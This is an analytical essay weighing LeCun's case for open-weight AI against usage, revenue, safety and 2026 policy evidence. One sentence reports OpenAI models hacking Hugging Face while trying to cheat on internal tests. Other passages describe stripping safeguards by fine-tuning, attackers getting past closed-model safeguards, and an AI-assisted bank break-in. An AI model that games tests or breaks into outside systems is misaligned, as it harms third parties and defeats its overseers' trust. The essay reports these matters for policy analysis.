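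Chinese models still led on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. One DeepSeek model handled nearly a third of all traffic. A year earlier, the weekly total was 7 trillion tokens and only one Chinese model made the top nine. Yicai groups models by country rather than openness, but Chinese models and open models overlap heavily.

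OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. As Yicai notes, its figures leave out model developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Customers who have settled on Claude or ChatGPT can buy directly, so OpenRouter tends to attract developers who compare models and watch prices. Its figures also count every token equally, whatever its price. A company that sends a million documents to a cheap model for sorting can outweigh a hundred companies that use an expensive one to write software.

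Some of the traffic missing from OpenRouter's data also goes to open models. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. OpenRouter's November total comes to 30 trillion a day. Open models clearly process a large share of the tokens in developers' AI traffic. Their share of all AI use is unknown, and it is probably much lower in chat apps for the general public.

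### What developers build on

Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, commissioned a survey with the research firm SlashData. It found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both. Open models are therefore widely used but have not displaced closed ones. A website owner who moved to Linux usually stopped paying for Solaris, whereas a developer can send easy requests to a cheap open model and hard ones to Claude in the same program.

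Open models are also more likely to stay experimental, reaching production (a product that people use) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames tooling rather than the models' capability. When SlashData asked developers about the challenges of using open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, 26% security and compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% deployment. Only 17% said performance wasn't good enough.

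If Mozilla is right, open models have a problem that Linux also had. Red Hat solved it by selling tested versions with support, and hosting companies could do the same for models. But the survey can't rule out capability as a cause, since developers who give their hardest tasks to closed models have little reason to complain about how open ones perform on them. Some gaps in Mozilla's own comparisons are large. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points (the rating system used in chess), which by the usual formula means winning about 63% of comparisons. Kimi K3 led on building web pages, so the best choice depends on the product.

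### Revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) adds that more than 11,900 customers each bring in over $100,000 a year. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. That loss is small for a company of its size, which doesn't fit LeCun's picture of closed services that survive only because investors cover most of the cost.

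Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners and treats the partners' cut as a cost, while OpenAI has counted only what it keeps.

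Developers of open-weight models earn far less. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, published accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, mostly from consumer apps, when Anthropic was taking in $1.4 billion in a single quarter. Zhipu reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024, mostly from installing models on customers' own machines. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving market and predate the surge in Chinese models' traffic.

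OpenRouter offers a more recent comparison and also publishes what its users spend. In *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一*, Liu (2026) found that Claude models took the largest share of spending in most task categories in November, although Chinese models processed far more tokens. In coding, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10%, and the DeepSeek model that led the traffic ranking for 5%. Part of the spending on an open model may go to a host instead of the developer.

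Shao and Graylin (2026) write in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that open models usually earn money from hosting fees. Red Hat and the cloud companies similarly made money from Linux, which they had not written alone. This arrangement suits hosts better than model developers, who still have to pay for the next model.

Open models can also hurt closed developers without earning much for their own. Zhao (2026), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that businesses are using increasing amounts of AI while their spending on it stays flat or shrinks. Zhao attributes this to open models, whose growing share pulls prices down. Something similar happened to Sun. But closed developers have also cut prices. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than a comparable OpenAI model, even after OpenAI had cut that model's price by 80%, according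 to Shao and Graylin. By the end of October, open models had lost much of their price advantage. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the most capable model at each budget, from 1% of the cost of GPT-5 to three times its cost. An open model was the best buy at 3% of those price points, down from 41% in June. Village is a software vendor and used its own scoring. The figure may also have changed since Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights a few days later. Even so, LeCun's premise that open models are cheaper no longer holds at every level of quality.

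### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's own releases are awkward for LeCun's forecast, because he first made it in their defence. Llama 4, released with open weights in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, different from the one it released. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little. That summer, a reorganisation put LeCun under Alexandr Wang, and Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter in July that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

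LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, mainly to pursue the research he now does at AMI Labs. Meta's retreat from openness was therefore not the obvious cause, and he left before it was complete. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first new flagship since Llama 4, without releasing the weights. The model scored 155 on Epoch's index, close to the leaders and well above the open models of the time. Meta had given its models away while it was behind, and its critics would have predicted that it would withhold one once it had nearly caught up.

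Meta then partly reversed course, releasing the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August. On 15 October, its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open version of Muse Spark itself. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says the whole model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The machines are expensive, but anyone can buy them, which brings large models a little closer to running on ordinary PCs, as Linux did to its benefit.

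Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Others evidently can't, so the model fails the Open Source Initiative's definition regardless of its training data. Llama's licence had a similar limit, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the best open-weight model from the United States. Amazon's Ergo took that title on 1 December. It scored 323 on Raschka's chart, against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed leaders. By that measure, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, and Muse Spark Open was no closer.

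### LeCun's reading of DeepSeek

LeCun wrote in January 2025 that open models were surpassing proprietary ones. He was reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that month. On the index that Raschka used, R1 matched o1-preview, which OpenAI had released 130 days earlier. By then OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced its successor, o3.

R1 did less well on other tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models closed the gap to o1 only in May 2025, with an updated R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models had still not closed the gap on the WeirdML tasks eleven months after o1-preview. So LeCun was wrong about capability. He can fairly say that the trend was in his favor, because Ihle and his co-authors found that the gap was smaller around R1's release than at any other time they studied, but it has grown since. He was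 early about use, since Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter only in the spring of 2026. Open models have never come close to proprietary ones in revenue.

LeCun also told people not to read R1 as China overtaking the United States. He was right about models overall, since American companies still have the best ones. But China did overtake the United States in open models, and that lead matters most if open models win, as he predicts.

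### Whether Llama helped China

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with LeCun for years, accuses Meta of helping China's AI industry by releasing Llama. He has a good case for the early period. The Beijing company 01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B, which it released in November 2023, four months after Llama 2. Yi scored 117 on Epoch's index, while the largest Llama 2, twice its size, scored 113. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of their first large model mostly followed Llama's. Both companies trained their own weights but took a proven design from Meta, which saved them time and failed experiments.

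In the same post about R1, LeCun acknowledged that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including PyTorch and Llama, and said that everybody could now benefit from DeepSeek's work. Judging by traffic on Fireworks and OpenRouter, American developers have done so. This is a good answer for somebody who wants AI to advance everywhere, but a weaker one for the senators he told in 2023 that sharing would keep the United States ahead.

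Shao and Graylin explain China's rise differently. American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies, so they had to make their models efficient. Publishing the weights let foreign cloud companies bear much of the cost of running the models, and let researchers elsewhere help improve them. This explains why Chinese models are cheap and open, but not how their developers learned to build them. Some American commentators point to distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Developers can distill closed models too, so if these commentators are right, keeping Llama's weights private would have removed only one of the sources Chinese developers learned from.

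The charge also fits only part of the timeline. When Ihle and his co-authors repeated their analysis with Chinese open models alone, the lag behind closed models was notably longer than for all open models before July 2024 and almost the same afterwards. Chinese developers caught up with Llama while Meta was still publishing strong models, as Marcus's account would predict. They then pulled ahead as Meta's models faltered, which they can't have learned to do from Llama.

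## Whether openness makes AI safer, as it was said to make software safer

LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that open platforms had won the internet, and the first reason he gave was that they were more secure. The future he predicts would be good for safety as well as competition if openness also makes AI models safer, but could be dangerous if it doesn't.

### Reading code and patching it

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the security case for open source as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Anyone can read the code, so one of thousands of readers will spot a flaw and report it. A maintainer then writes a patch, and everyone who runs the program installs the new version. If a company hides its code, only its own staff can read it, but attackers still probe the finished product.

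Openness has a mixed record of making software safer. In 2014 engineers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The maintainers published a fix within a week or so. But the flaw had been in the public code for two years, and Netcraft estimated that half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and few outsiders were reading the code.

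Ten years later, somebody slipped a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, after spending about two years earning the project's trust. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to the back door before most systems had installed it. He could trace it because the code was open, but the attacker had hidden the malicious part in binary test files, which people don't read.

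A model's weights are more like those test files than like source code. Researchers who have the weights can watch the model's internal activity or retrain it to see what changes, which customers of a closed service can't do. Outsiders can therefore test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they can't find its faults by reading the weights. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how such models behave.

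The comparison with software fails most badly on patching. A flaw in a web server endangers the company that runs it, so the company wants the fix, and installing it shuts the attackers out. A capable model in the wrong hands mostly endangers other people. A developer who finds that its model gives hackers too much help can publish a corrected version but can't recall the first one, and a hacker has good reason to keep the old copy. Fine-tuning can also remove an open model's safeguards. The House committees put the computing cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars for one leading Chinese model.

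Developers may be able to make some dangerous abilities harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, left documents about dangerous biology out of models' training data so that safeguards had less knowledge to hold back. This made the models resistant to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, without making them worse at unrelated tasks. But the models were small, and they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The approach would also be difficult to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

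### Who should hold the weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has compared publishing a large model's weights to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He has said in interviews that most groups can't build an atomic bomb because they can't get the fissile material, and most criminals can't build a large model because they can't afford to train one. Publishing the weights removes that barrier, since fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of training. On Hinton's argument, the high training costs that make it hard for volunteers to produce an open model also make it more dangerous to give one away.

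Yoshua Bengio, the third winner, is closer to LeCun than Hinton is. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that he had long supported open science and thought sharing had done a great deal of good, but he objected to extending it automatically to systems that match or exceed human abilities. He thought governments answerable to voters, not the company that owns the model, should decide where sharing should stop.

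LeCun's answer to both is that control by a few firms is the greater danger. Bengio's strong reply is that publishing the weights doesn't make everybody equal, because whoever owns the most computing power can run more copies of the same model, for longer, and improve it faster. Governments can also break up or regulate a powerful company, at least in principle, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. LeCun could answer that companies powerful enough to shape what everybody reads may also be powerful enough to block such laws. Both dangers are hard to reverse, but a dangerous release takes effect much sooner.

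Closed models can also cause harm without any outsider misusing them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal tests (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). This is evidence against equating "closed" with "safe". In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed instead to the value of having a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face did. The victim of a modified open model may never find out who was running it.

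### Printing presses and bioweapons

In his June 2026 keynote, LeCun compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism", according to Belshaw's transcript. He said people in industry and academia had greatly overstated the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The comparison between restricting AI and censoring books works for a model that answers questions. Censors have often claimed to protect the public, and a rule that lets officials decide what a model may tell people invites the same abuse. The comparison works less well for an agent, which can act on information as well as provide it. A capable agent can find a flaw in a bank's software, write a program that exploits it and run the program. LeCun can fairly reply that the law could punish the break-in without restricting the tool, as it does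 with most tools. That works if the police can find the culprit and the damage is bearable. People keep returning to biological weapons in this debate because those conditions may not hold there.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, LeCun said that a language model gave a would-be bioweapon maker little that a search engine and a library didn't. In his view, getting a list of instructions is easy compared with the laboratory work, which is much harder than people think. A randomised trial has since supported him. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat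 better on most of the individual steps.

The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and later ones may help more with the part LeCun considers hard. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models already gave better advice on failed experiments than PhD-level scientists did. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei also worried that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Because one success could be catastrophic, a low success rate among novices is less reassuring than it would be for most crimes. LeCun was right about the models he was discussing in 2024, but his argument may not hold for those of 2027.

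### Marginal risk, worked through for hacking

Much of this dispute is about what to compare an open model with. Marginal risk is the danger that a released model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and hacking was one of their examples. Their method has six steps:

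1. **Name the threat.** Attackers use an open model to find flaws in software automatically.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had programs that bombard software with random input until it breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software companies ran the same programs on their own code, paid outsiders for reports of flaws, and issued patches.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 there was little, because open models were poor at finding flaws.
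5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** Defenders could use the models as well.
6. **State the assumptions.** The main one was that defenders would keep pace.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, which was reasonable at the time. Their conclusion also supported LeCun's claim that tools for finding flaws help defenders as much as attackers.

The fourth step looks different in 2026. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Their head start lasted five months, until September, when an American developer, which the House committees don't name, reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, at a level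 comparable to Mythos Preview. The US standards institute NIST called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to press reports that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much the model helped, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded with older tools or a closed model.

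Closed models' safeguards are far from perfect, which reduces the marginal risk of open models. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, one of its newest closed models, refuses 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, which nobody does for a model running on the attacker's own machine.

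GPT-6 Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular gave both models challenges on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, though neither model solved any at the top level. On another Irregular test, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra, and Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller, well-defined tasks at least once.

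Astra is a closed model, so these results don't show that open models can do the same. But if open models stay about half a year behind closed ones in hacking, somebody will publish a model as capable as Astra during 2027, and anyone who downloads it will be able to remove its safeguards.

LeCun's point about defenders still has merit, because a closed model that refuses hacking requests will also refuse some people who are trying to protect their own networks. An open model lets a small hospital or a security researcher work without asking permission. Developers of closed models can give vetted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the developer chooses who gets it. After a model finds a flaw, an attacker needs to exploit it only once, whereas defenders must write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Equal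 access is therefore most useful to organisations that patch quickly and least useful where people depend on old equipment that they can't easily update.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, also tended to support the critics on misuse. It found that technical safeguards were improving but limited, and that misuse was harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also recognised that open models benefit research and people with fewer resources. Comparing each release only with the one before it is a weak test here too, because each new open model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger keeps growing.

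### California's SB 1047

The argument first became a legislative fight in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test for "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and be able to shut the model down.

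LeCun campaigned against the bill on X. He argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and that making developers liable for what others built with their models would stop them from releasing open models, which would hurt start-ups and universities. He also dismissed the existential risk that motivated the bill as an illusion. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and, with two other professors, called it the bare minimum for effective regulation.

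Wiener met part of the objection with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and passed responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, which include stripping out safeguards. LeCun was therefore right that the bill would burden open models more. Its supporters could answer that this was the purpose, because only the developer can prevent the harm before the weights are released.

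The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He said it focused on the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The first reason doesn't support LeCun's argument, since it implies that more models might need rules, but the second resembles his distinction between technology and applications.

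### Washington in July 2026

The federal debate that began when Moonshot released Kimi K3 was about China as much as safety. Senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The administration also said it supported open weights in general, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

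On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the same letter with more than 200 names, including Google and OpenAI. It opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose movement produced the software that now supports most of the internet, and says the United States "now faces a similar choice" with AI. Like LeCun, the signatories apply the security argument for open-source software to AI. They wrote that open source showed transparency can be safer than secrecy, so AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

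The letter concedes more than LeCun usually does in saying that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It doesn't explain how a community's repairs would make a model safer when a dangerous user prefers the unrepaired copy.

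Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and Amodei published his reply on the night of 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

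The same tests would affect open and closed models differently. A tester can judge a closed model together with its safeguards and monitoring, but must assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards. A closed model might therefore pass while an open model with the same hacking ability fails. New training methods might narrow this difference, and Amodei thinks the tests should settle whether open models are riskier. Still, LeCun has reason to suspect that a rule requiring these tests would restrict the most capable open models first, even if nobody proposes a ban.

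Everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Forlini pointed to Nvidia's chip sales and to companies such as Replit, which build on other people's models and want them cheap. According to The Decoder's account of the Times reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which is in tension with Amodei's statement and OpenAI's signature. LeCun has good reason to suspect that safety arguments can serve closed companies, but the same suspicion applies equally to security arguments from companies that profit from open models.

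The administration backed away from a ban and in August settled on a voluntary arrangement in which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text says the arrangement should not restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. LeCun ranks these dangers similarly.

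Congress has been more wary of Chinese models. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying or using them, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and cover models derived from Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted in mid-October that neither was yet law and that the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation.

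In their November report, the chairmen of the two House committees used a different precedent from LeCun's, comparing Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. An open model differs in that its users can keep running their copy even if the supplier cuts them off. But they still depend on someone for the next version, and the committees note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They recommend, among other things, building a competitive American open-weight model and finding out which Chinese models are already in use. As of early December 2026, American companies could still download and run the Chinese models.
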